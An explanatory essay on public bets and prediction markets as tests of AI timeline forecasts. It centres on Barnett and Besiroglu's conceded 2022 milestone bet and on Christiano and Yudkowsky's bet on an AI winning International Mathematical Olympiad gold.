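# Public bets and prediction markets as checks on AI timelines

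## Why people bet on AI progress, and how to tell whether a bet works

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Informed people's estimates range from a couple of years to several decades, and argument alone has not resolved the disagreement, so some of them bet. In a public bet, two people agree on a condition, a date and a sum of money, and publish the terms. Others trade on prediction markets, where a contract pays out if a stated event happens and traders read its price as a probability.

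The San Francisco Bay Area is home to several leading AI companies and to the rationalist community, a network around the forum LessWrong and related blogs in which public betting on one's beliefs is a long-standing norm. Critics say short timelines have also become a local custom there. Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, uses the name "San Francisco Consensus" for the view that AI systems will soon begin to improve themselves and that progress will then accelerate sharply. In December 2025 he put that point four years away, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He explained the name on a podcast, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt*, by saying that "everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway." A skeptic would point out that this describes only the people Schmidt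 knows.

The suspicion is that social pressure can shape an engineer's view of AI timelines even if nobody pushes her to agree. When her colleagues, flatmates and friends all expect AGI within five years, she stops hearing the other view from anyone she respects, and saying "forty years" at dinner would be socially awkward. A LessWrong post about invisible social consensus describes this passive pressure as probably the biggest blind spot people have about their own decisions. A San Francisco columnist conceded the general point in *What San Francisco's AI billboards say about the state of the industry* (2026): "we live in a bubble, and we know it."

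Insiders explain the gap between themselves and everyone else differently. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, reports their complaint that outsiders fail to appreciate how fast and how visibly the systems are improving. On this account, the engineers agree with one another because they saw the same evidence first. Both explanations predict this agreement, so we can't use it to choose between them, and Schmidt's remark and the columnist's are only impressions. A long enough record of forecasts with dates attached would help, because forecasts based on evidence should be more likely than those picked up from friends to come true about as often as their holders said they would.

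In early 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer, an AI skeptic, offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would stay basically normal until February 2029. DeBoer chose economic statistics as the test because he thought fuzzy terms like AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly," as Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy*.

### Hanson's markets and Tabarrok's tax

The idea is much older than the current argument about AI. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that scholars get ahead by telling a good story to the insiders who review their papers and grants. Being right brings them little reward, he wrote, because they are usually proved right long after the tenure decision. He proposed a market in which anyone could bet on how a scientific dispute would be resolved, and in which journalists and funding agencies would treat the current price as the consensus.

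Hanson's best illustration is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. With such a market, Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1 to 4, risking one unit to win four, which amounts to claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. Instead of only ridiculing the theory, geologists who called it impossible would have had to bet money to push the 20% down or let it stand, with everything it implied about the importance of his work. Hanson also wanted a public score for each trader, and he could not imagine an opinionated person too cautious to risk even $10 a year to earn one. He didn't expect people to bet when they were just thinking aloud, only when they said "this is the way it is, why won't you agree?"

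Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics later tried a version of this, with a market on which psychology findings would fail to replicate. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) traces the project to a conversation in a bar about Hanson's paper. The statisticians' blog post *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) raised the concern that most traders have not run an experiment, so they add only their opinions to the market. The same concern applies to AI timelines, since no experiment today can settle what systems will do in 2030. If most of the traders belong to one social circle, the price will mostly reflect that circle's opinion.

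The slogan "a bet is a tax on bullshit" comes from Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, who was defending the forecaster Nate Silver. During the 2012 presidential race, Silver gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning, later 80.9%, and the television host Joe Scarborough called him a joke. Silver offered to bet Scarborough $1,000, then $2,000, with the money going to the American Red Cross (The Week, *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*). The public editor of the New York Times, which carried Silver's blog, scolded him for it. Tabarrok's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) argues that a bet costs a bullshitter more than an honest person, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

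The tax equals the gap between the probability a person states and the one he believes, multiplied by the money in the pot. Suppose a pundit says that an event has a 70% chance but privately believes 30%. At the odds he stated, he must stake $70 to win $30. By his private estimate, he has a 30% chance of winning $30 and a 70% chance of losing $70, for an expected loss of $40. If he really believed 70%, he would expect to break even.

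Someone who is sincere but wrong therefore does not feel the tax when he agrees to the bet. This matters in the Bay Area because people who absorb a belief from friends usually hold it sincerely and will readily bet on it. Tabarrok's second argument does apply to them. In *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), he wrote that the prospect of a bet makes people think harder and state their claims more exactly, since nobody can bet on an attitude. Losing may also change their minds if they are willing to learn from it.

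### What the odds imply

A bettor who stakes S dollars to win W dollars breaks even if he wins S/(S + W) of the time. Someone who stakes $3 to win $1 that an event won't happen therefore breaks even if the event has a 25% chance of happening. If he thinks the chance is 10%, he expects to make 60 cents on average (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $3). Someone who stakes $10 to win $1 that an event will happen breaks even if it has about a 91% chance.

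These break-even figures, called implied probabilities, are only limits on what each bettor believes. A person who takes the $3-to-$1 bet, if he cares only about money, thinks the chance is below 25%, but onlookers can't tell whether he thinks it is 24% or 1%. Likewise, they learn only that his opponent thinks it is above 25%. Long deadlines make the figure even less informative. If both parties hand over their stakes at the start, $10 tied up for five years to win $1 returns $11, while the same $10 in a bond at 4% grows to about $12.17, so even a bettor certain of winning should refuse.

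In a prediction market, trading sets the odds. Hanson starts with John and Mary, who each bet $5 on whether it will rain on Monday. He then replaces their bet with a bank that sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one coupon will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and the owners can sell either coupon to anybody. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%. John and Mary's odds are fixed once they agree on them, whereas the coupon price moves whenever someone with money disagrees with it. A trader who changes his mind can also sell before Monday.

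The odds in a public bet can differ widely from the market's. In February 2016 the journalist Steve Pearlstein bet the economist Bryan Caplan $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican nomination. Caplan (2016) notes that betting markets then gave Cruz about a 10% chance. At that price, $50 would have bought Pearlstein contracts paying $500 if Cruz won, a profit of $450 compared with the $50 Caplan offered. Readers asked why Pearlstein hadn't used the market, and one guessed that he valued appearing on Caplan's widely read blog. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, had made the general point that a market pays people more for being right when few others agree, while an even-odds bet pays the same no matter how many agree.

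### Why a bet may reveal no belief

The clearest counterexample is a pair of bets on inflation. The economist Brad DeLong promised the blogger Noah Smith a pizza dinner, plus 49 times its cost in cash, if core inflation passed 5% within three years while unemployment stayed high (DeLong 2014, *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*). Smith then took the other side in a bet with Patrick Chovanec, at 25 to 1. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would collect the value of 50 dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. If it didn't, he would lose one dinner to DeLong and win one from Chovanec (Rice 2015, *Betting odds*). Smith would either gain 25 dinners or break even, so he didn't need a view about inflation to make the bets.

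Smith (2013), in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, applied a point from finance: the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns, so people sometimes bet to hedge. Commenters on a LessWrong thread about Smith's post gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes so that he would have some consolation if they didn't exist and his life's work had been wasted. Similarly, an AI engineer who expects fast progress could sensibly bet on slow progress if her savings are in her employer's shares. Commenters on the thread also noted that hedging on a large scale can shift market prices.

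Wealth and temperament also affect how much people bet, so the size of a bet is an imperfect measure of confidence. A $1,000 stake matters less to a rich person than to someone for whom it is a month's rent, and a cautious person bets less than a reckless one with the same opinion. Hanson acknowledged this in 1990 but thought it would usually distort prices only slightly. He made an exception for the claim that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, because few people would bet on it even if they believed it. Some people with short AI timelines believe something close to that, and others expect a catastrophe after which nobody could collect.

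Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, criticized betting more broadly. In a 2013 post, he wrote that the reward for small personal bets is pride, including pride in being the sort of person who bets, and he compared such bets to sports loyalties. To learn what people really think, he suggested looking at whom they married and how they spend their money and time.

Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that ordinary people compartmentalize. They barely consider their views on inflation when they choose a pension fund, but rely on little else when asked to bet on it. He seems to be right about hedging, at least when the sums are small and the bettor doesn't already have a large stake in the outcome. Hardly anyone fits a $100 wager into a financial plan. But this also supports Cowen, because people who bet so little must be doing it for some reason other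 than the money. Caplan also calls people who refuse to bet shifty, which is too hasty. An economist at Econlib who dislikes such challenges compares them to boys taunting a friend who won't pull a girl's ponytail, when the friend may be afraid or just polite.

Betting serves two functions that have become mixed together. A bet can discipline the bettor's beliefs by making them state a claim exactly, lose money if they are wrong, and think differently afterwards. It can also signal to other people that the bettor is confident, honest or one of them. Tabarrok claimed that betting has both benefits. Hanson deliberately built signaling into his plan because he wanted people who bet on their views to earn the social credit that do-gooders get. In a community that grants this credit, a member can lose the money and still benefit overall.

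### Five tests

Whether a particular bet corrected anyone is a factual matter, and five questions go most of the way to answering it.

1. Did the terms capture the belief in dispute? Turning a vague view into a checkable condition always loses something, and Caplan accepts in *Betting Rules* that a bet may settle only a narrower question than the one people were arguing about. One of deBoer's conditions is that unemployment be no higher than 18%. If AI pushed it to 12%, that condition would still hold, though few people would call the economy normal.

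2. Could the stake hurt? A reader at Econlib (2016) asked whether all of Caplan's open bets together even came to $1,000, and called the sums a pittance next to a professor's salary. Embarrassment can stand in for money, but only for a bettor with a reputation to lose, in front of an audience that will remember.

3. Did the loser concede or pay? The economist Bob Murphy lost a bet on inflation and said so, without claiming to have been right in some deeper sense. Econlib's *Hail Bob Murphy* (2012) praises him for it, and adds an oath never to shame a losing opponent. A concession can also come too early, before the condition has been met.

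4. Did the loser's later forecasts change? Paying up doesn't settle this. The lesson Murphy announced was never to bet against a man who was studying the Federal Reserve before he was born, which is a joke about his opponent and leaves his theory of inflation where it was. Hanson gave a starker case when he published his paper in *Social Epistemology* in 1995. The biologist Paul Ehrlich lost a famous bet on resource scarcity to the economist Julian Simon, kept his predictions as they were, and would not bet again.

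5. Did onlookers change theirs? After Simon's win, editorial writers granted him the victory and then challenged him to bet on some more meaningful indicator, without offering any money of their own. Onlookers also see a skewed sample. Caplan reports 23 wins from 23 bets, a record that *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, on a Columbia University statistics blog, finds amazing and sets about explaining. The same post points out that the public hears about some bets and never about others. A perfect record is good evidence that a man chooses his bets well. It is weaker evidence about any one of the subjects he bet on, and an onlooker who wants to revise a timeline needs the second kind.

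## The 2022 offer to bet against short timelines, conceded by both its authors

In April 2022, after reading a week's worth of striking AI papers, a LessWrong user posted a call for a "fire alarm." The user put the chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%, and argued that the leaders of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to the rationalist community, should therefore change course. On 9 April, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022) that the claim was strongly overstated and might push those leaders into acting hastily. They offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. A day later, the user withdrew the call for an alarm as rash but stood by the probability estimate.

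Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one of them would happen by 1 January 2026:

- A model scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt and with every test case passed.
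- An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, on problems clearly absent from its training data.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent from cloud companies.
- A robot washes dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, at close to human speed and with an error rate below 1%.
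- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent.

The 2026 bet was at even odds, so it suited anyone who thought at least two milestones were more likely than not to be met. A second version ran to 1 January 2030 at 3 to 1 in the two men's favor, so anyone taking it needed to be more than 75% sure of winning. Two people accepted. Tomás B. put $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

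A bet that loses if any two of seven milestones are met is riskier than it looks. If each milestone had an independent 25% chance, at least two would be met about 56% of the time. Real milestones aren't independent, because one better model can pass several tests at once. If all seven were either met or missed together, the chance of losing would be only 25%. Barnett seems to have had some sense of the risk. When he announced the two bets, he wrote that he expected to lose the 2030 one and had taken it because 3 to 1 was good odds. Onlookers who took the offer as a confident forecast of slow progress were reading too much into it.

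### What readers objected to

The most damaging objection was that the bet didn't contradict the post it answered, because a person who puts 30% on a crisis can consistently refuse a bet that is worth taking only if they are more than 50% or 75% sure of something related. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should put far more than 30% on them. That reply is fair for the exams and mathematics problems but weaker for the physical tasks. One commenter imagined an AGI that had become dictator of every country and still couldn't wash dishes. The original poster agreed that driving and handling objects depended on skills largely separate from the software engineering that made the scenario frightening. They thought only MMLU and APPS were likely in the world the post described, with the two mathematics items as other candidates.

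Others noted that Helm-Burger's $1,500 would earn him $500 after almost eight years, a return of about 3.8% a year, and that he couldn't use the money if he were dead. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts to reduce this problem. Helm-Burger wasn't worried about such details. He wrote that he wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously, and that the sum wouldn't change how he lived.

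One side was openly signaling, and a reader accused the other side of doing the same. The reader complained that people with long timelines have the privilege of offering bets from a calm position, while those raising the alarm sound desperate. Barnett denied posing as a "calm and arrogant long-timelines guy," but admitted the post could have given that impression. He also objected to readers who treated the offer as a bad argument, since he had meant it only as a bet.

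The post still collected about 200 points, and a moderator who was excited about bets on timelines promoted it to the front page. The post raising the alarm had stayed on its author's personal blog. One commenter worried that people were upvoting whatever supported their own opinion. Another later told Barnett that he would keep his credibility even if he lost, because making a bet "is virtuous."

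Far fewer people took the bet than applauded the offer. Many members claimed to have short timelines, and a reader later wondered whether they really believed them. They may not have, but two stakes of $500 had already used up the $1,000 on offer, and at least one person who wanted to bet assumed he was too late. Barnett thought few people bet because few had noticed how weak some of the benchmarks were.

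A commenter who works with robots made the most detailed forecast in the thread. He predicted that the milestones for MATH, APPS, MMLU, the Olympiad and the dishwashing robot would all remain unmet past 2030. Helm-Burger offered him the same 3-to-1 bet, but he said he wasn't interested in betting money.

### Two early concessions

That summer, Google's model Minerva scored over 50% on MATH, up from a previous best of 6.9%. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. He also downloaded the dataset and read the problems, apparently for the first time. Until then he had relied on what other people said about it, including the researchers who built it, who called it difficult. Many of the problems could be solved just by plugging numbers into a formula. The old record was also unimpressive, since it belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small and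 dated model.

By November he expected to lose. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he conceded both bets, 11 months after making the offer and almost three years before the first deadline. Besiroglu also conceded, on 23 December 2023. One of the winners reported that both men had paid him, and promised to spend the money on equipment for his AI safety research. He reserved the right to reverse the payment if the world turned out better than expected.

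Neither man had clearly lost when he conceded. Readers declared the MMLU milestone met as soon as GPT-4 came out, but GPT-4's score of 86.4% was an average, and Barnett pointed out that it didn't put every subject above 80%, as the terms required. Another reader thought a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might settle the computing milestone, but the terms counted the cost of one training run, not the price of a machine. Barnett said he was thinking of paying early partly because he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory. He added that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality, which wouldn't be interesting.

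The concession was graceful, and most readers congratulated everyone involved. But it reflected Barnett's forecast in March 2023 and his willingness to keep arguing about it, and did not yet establish anything about AI.

In a retrospective posted shortly before he conceded, he called the offer a really bad bet even for someone with medium or long timelines, and went through the milestones one at a time. MMLU scores were already on course to pass 90% within a few years, and random guessing earns 25%. The computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, and he reckoned that another three and a half years at that pace, a 128-fold increase, would easily lose him that milestone. About 80% of MATH was routine. A DeepMind paper had shown that wrong programs could pass the APPS tests. He suspected that he had picked up an exaggerated sense of how hard Olympiad gold was from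 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and former contestant. For the Tesla milestone, he hadn't realized that many people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone that still looked to him like a sound prediction.

Barnett is too hard on himself in places. A reader noted that ordinary people score only about 35% on MMLU and experts about 90%, so 80% is a substantial score. But the central mistake is clear. Commenting on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, Barnett wrote that he hadn't realized that simply extending past trends implied they would lose unless progress slowed a lot. Extending those trends required no inside knowledge, and both men worked at Epoch AI, a research group that Besiroglu co-founded and that is best known for charting them.

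### Which milestones had fallen by the deadline

AI systems had clearly met two of the milestones. Leading models passed 90% on MATH during 2024, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems. Two milestones were enough to decide the 2026 bet, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost it anyway, though on a strict reading perhaps not until more than two years after Barnett paid.

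Whether the other benchmark conditions were met is less clear than people remember. Average MMLU scores rose far above 80%, but the condition applied to each of the 57 subjects, so a low score in one would leave it unmet. The APPS condition required a published score, and developers have largely moved on to newer programming tests. Barnett had foreseen this, writing on Manifold that the two of them might avoid losing if people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks they had chosen. The losing side could also have disputed the MATH result, since the terms excluded models that had seen the test questions in training. Readers pointed to a 2024 paper as evidence of such leakage. Others replied that the paper's altered problems might just be harder, and that the best American models had held up well on a newly written set of school mathematics questions.

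Nobody has come near 10^30 operations in a training run. The $1 billion alternative is harder to judge because companies rarely disclose what a single run used. Neither physical milestone has been met. Robots can handle dishes in demonstrations, but the terms called for a public report with failure rates and timings, and Tesla would have had to publish an error rate that counted every human intervention. A reader who returned to the argument about three years later also noticed that the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met but the two "real world" ones had not.

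Barnett chose benchmarks because he wanted milestones acceptable both to people who expect AI to transform the economy gradually and to people who expect almost no economic effect until a sudden leap. Both groups expected high test scores before AGI, and to a large extent so did Barnett. He doubted that large changes in the world would soon follow high scores, but none of the seven milestones measured economic change, so the bet was a poor test of the disagreement that had prompted it. Putting more weight on robots and cars wouldn't have fixed this, since the people raising the alarm had never said those would come first. A condition about AI doing paid work, or writing important algorithms for an AI company, as one commenter suggested, would have tested the disagreement better.

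### Whether losing changed their minds

Barnett shortened his timeline, but he didn't mention the bet as a cause when he explained the change. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) put his median date for transformative AI at 2047 and the most likely year at around 2035. He counted AI as transformative if world output grew by more than 30% in a year or something equally significant happened. His earlier median for change on that scale was about 2070.

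He gave several reasons. Using ChatGPT and other language models had convinced him that step-by-step reasoning was less of an obstacle than he'd thought. He had built a forecasting model with a median of 2037. He now took more seriously the idea that AI would speed up AI research, and that companies might spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He also expected regulation to delay things by 3 to 10 years, rather than the 20 he had once imagined.

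Barnett also gave as a reason that he had seen almost everyone else moving to shorter timelines, which bears on the suspicion that people in these circles absorb timelines from one another. He wrote that a substantial update seemed right even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. He deserves credit for acknowledging that effect, but nobody can check how much he allowed for it.

The bet gave Barnett a reason to examine the MATH dataset, but he did so about three months after he had committed the money. This partly supports Tabarrok's claim that a wager makes people examine what they are saying. Barnett concluded that the dataset was easy, and said at the time that the MATH result had moved his AGI median by only a few years. When a commenter proposed a second bet with a replacement for MATH, he declined, saying that he had been careless the first time and didn't want to do the research needed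 for a good replacement.

After the retrospective, a reader told Barnett that if the bet was a test of the claim that danger would arrive between 2025 and 2029, and he had lost, he should now accept the claim to be consistent. Barnett refused. He said his median for an AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median for one that radically transforms human life was still 2047. He had described the same gap between benchmark results and economic effects when he announced the bets in April 2022, so his refusal was reasonable and he was not moving the goalposts. It also confirms that the bet had not tested his main belief. The reader who looked back three years later wrote that the original alarm had been right and that the skeptics had been wrong to push back.

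Both men have since bet on faster progress, Barnett against Caplan over university exams and Besiroglu against the mathematician Daniel Litt over research papers. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also announced a San Francisco startup that aims to fully automate the economy, a market they estimated at $60 trillion a year in wages worldwide. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practice office tasks, starting with software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

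The founding statement marks a smaller change of view than it seems to. It describes current models as unreliable and unable to carry out long plans without going off course. This is the gap between test scores and useful work that Barnett had pointed to earlier, now presented as a business opportunity. The reception was much colder than the lost bet's. Fortune quoted Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu a traitor.

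In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was discussing paying around $1.5 billion to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff. The following month, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the hiring deal and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind since August. By Cowen's test of how people spend their money and time, the company is far stronger evidence of what the two men believe than a $1,000 bet was. But it doesn't indicate when they expect full automation, because a firm that sells training environments can do very well whether that comes in 2030 or 2050.

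## Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Math Olympiad

In February 2022, two months before Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025 at under 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Both men work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Christiano had led an alignment team at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They staked credibility instead of money, and Christiano worked out how much the loser would give up.

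Neither man doubted that AI could transform the world within a few decades. They disagreed about how suddenly it would happen.

### A dispute with few testable claims

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, merely very powerful AI will already be changing the economy. Specifically, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that when a technology would earn a lot of money, many people invest in it and work on it, so it improves in small steps and nobody leaps far ahead.

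Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano, he argued that a small improvement in a design can have an enormous effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's impact. He also noted that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems from the start.

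These views differ enormously about the final years before transformative AI but hardly at all about the next few years. When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked again in November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from far less play than earlier systems needed. He thought it might refute Christiano's view. Christiano wasn't very surprised by it. He guessed that it was a fourfold improvement or somewhat more, after gains of about twofold and fourfold in the previous two years, in a niche where few people worked. He would have been surprised by a big commercial application that came from a clever idea in a neglected field.

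Christiano offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky wanted to name. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to find one Christiano would have strong opinions about, and that he thought the future was mostly unpredictable anyway. They considered betting on how good and how profitable machine translation would be in 2024, but both expected it to work well and earn little profit.

Yudkowsky also listed events he thought more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was, such as average programmers earning $10 million a year, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and he thought the $10 trillion model would come only after humanity had faced the danger from AI. He did offer a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but conceded that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before then unless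 the world was about to end. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days," as Christiano put it in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

Part of the difficulty was that Yudkowsky spreads his probability over many possible futures. Someone who does that rarely says that a particular surprise will happen, only that it is more likely than other people think. If he gives surprises a 20% chance and his opponent gives them 5%, one event is weak evidence about who is right. They need a batch of similar questions, but Christiano and Yudkowsky found only one question.

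### How they arrived at 8% and 16%

Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about theorem-proving programs. Christiano's first reaction was that an AI winning Olympiad gold was significantly more than five years away. He gave it a probability of about 1% for 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025. After someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8%, Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least 16% and that he would need to look into the matter before going further.

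Christiano read the problems from the previous ten contests. Contestants get six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. He had remembered gold as usually requiring five full solutions, but found that four were enough more often than he had thought. He could imagine a very impressive theorem prover winning gold in two of the ten years, and thought gold looked tough but possible in four others. He raised his forecast for gold to 8%.

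He kept 4% for a harder feat, solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. He defined that as problem 6, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

Christiano also admitted that other people in effective altruism, who kept giving higher estimates than his, had probably swayed him. Bets are supposed to correct this kind of peer influence, but here it probably helped set the odds.

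Unusually, Christiano also announced in advance how losing would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff," the abrupt change Yudkowsky expected, would rise from 30% to about 50%. A silver or bronze medal would change neither figure.

But Christiano warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and a gold medal would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, profitable fields, which was the central question in the dispute. He still thought a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual increases in model size. That was his reason for the 20-point change on hard takeoff, though the change looks large for a test he considered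 so indirect.

### Epistemic credit, measured in bits

The scoring rule starts with an onlooker who trusts both men equally. She multiplies her trust in each man by the probability he gave to what happened. If an AI wins gold, to which Yudkowsky gave 16% and Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky gets twice Christiano's weight. Each doubling is one bit, so this is a gain of log₂(16/8) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky. If no AI wins gold, to which Christiano gave 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, the ratio is about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor, a gain of log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

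Christiano stood to lose far more than he could win, which is fair when both sides think he is unlikely to lose. A co-founder of Manifold converted the terms into mana, the site's play money. If each man started with 1,000 mana, Christiano would risk 333 to win 37.

The expected gain was small for both. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky would gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits on average. If it was 8%, Christiano would gain about 0.04. At that rate, a forecaster who was right about the odds would need 20 or more independent bets like this to expect to gain one bit. Christiano wished for a larger set of bets.

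One reader objected that even this was too generous. Since neither man had put much work into the question, the reader would multiply Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 after a win, instead of doubling it. Christiano largely agreed. He moved the doubling rule into a footnote and called it unreasonable as a recommendation, though he still endorsed the method in general. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while readers wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

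The rule also rewards people who have no model. Another reader posted a forecast of 30% and, when asked why, cited "just an intuition" that the task would be easier than most people expected. With a gold medal, that reader would score about 0.9 bits more than Yudkowsky and 1.9 more than Christiano. A third commenter thought most deep-learning researchers would go above 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have liked Yudkowsky's opinion to be the unusual one.

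### The Manifold market and its two judges

The co-founder also opened a market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had done it. Soon after it opened, one trader pushed the price from 58% to 40%, but complained that the position would tie up funds for years. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, a silver-medal score, although some solutions took up to three days. The price was 69% that day. By January 2025, after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, the price had reached 85%.

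Traders then argued about the terms. One wanted to test OpenAI's newest models on the 2024 problems right away, since the original forecasts covered every contest from 2022 to 2025. He argued that a gold score by a model that had never seen those problems would settle the bet in spirit. Another pointed out that the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on. Christiano ruled in the Manifold thread that he would judge only the 2025 contest, and said he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

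A larger gap was that Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025." In April, a trader complained on the same page that by December every new model would have trained on the problems and their published solutions. Because the market would resolve yes if either man said yes, he thought it was biased toward yes. He preferred a sister market with stricter rules, which stood at 77%. In May, another trader asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on edge cases, and Yudkowsky replied on the page that he and Christiano would probably work out how the debate had settled and write it up.

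Christiano eventually posted detailed rules. The AI had to finish each day's three problems within 4.5 hours, and only complete solutions counted. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one, but Christiano would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible. He would have put the probability at 10% rather than 8% if the rules had allowed attempts until the end of the year. He wrote that he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, "but it's not crazy."

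The market price fell from 82% on 24 May to 45% on 12 July, three days before the contest. Stricter rules may explain part of the fall, and some traders also doubted that the new models could handle combinatorics or write rigorous proofs. The price therefore combined forecasts of what AI could do and how two judges would rule, and onlookers couldn't separate them.

A real-money contract on the same event, *ai wins math olympiad in 2025*, had the opposite result. Its terms relied on the websites of two prizes, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Math Olympiad, for evidence that an AI had won. After the year ended, traders were paying 99.9 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the answer was no.

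### Two gold medals and an unusual exam

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points, exactly enough for gold. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog, a researcher said that the company didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The Manifold price jumped to 93%. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The market resolved yes, which Christiano confirmed.

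Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, so Christiano's forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem held up. DeepMind's system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Under Christiano's definition, this made problem 3 the hardest that year, and the system didn't solve it.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gave the most detailed criticism of the excitement. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. He rated the five solved problems at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. In May, a Google model solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and DeepMind's 2024 system had already solved one rated 40.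 The 2025 exam therefore gave the new models almost no chance to show a new ability, because five problems were within the reach of existing AI and the sixth was far beyond it.

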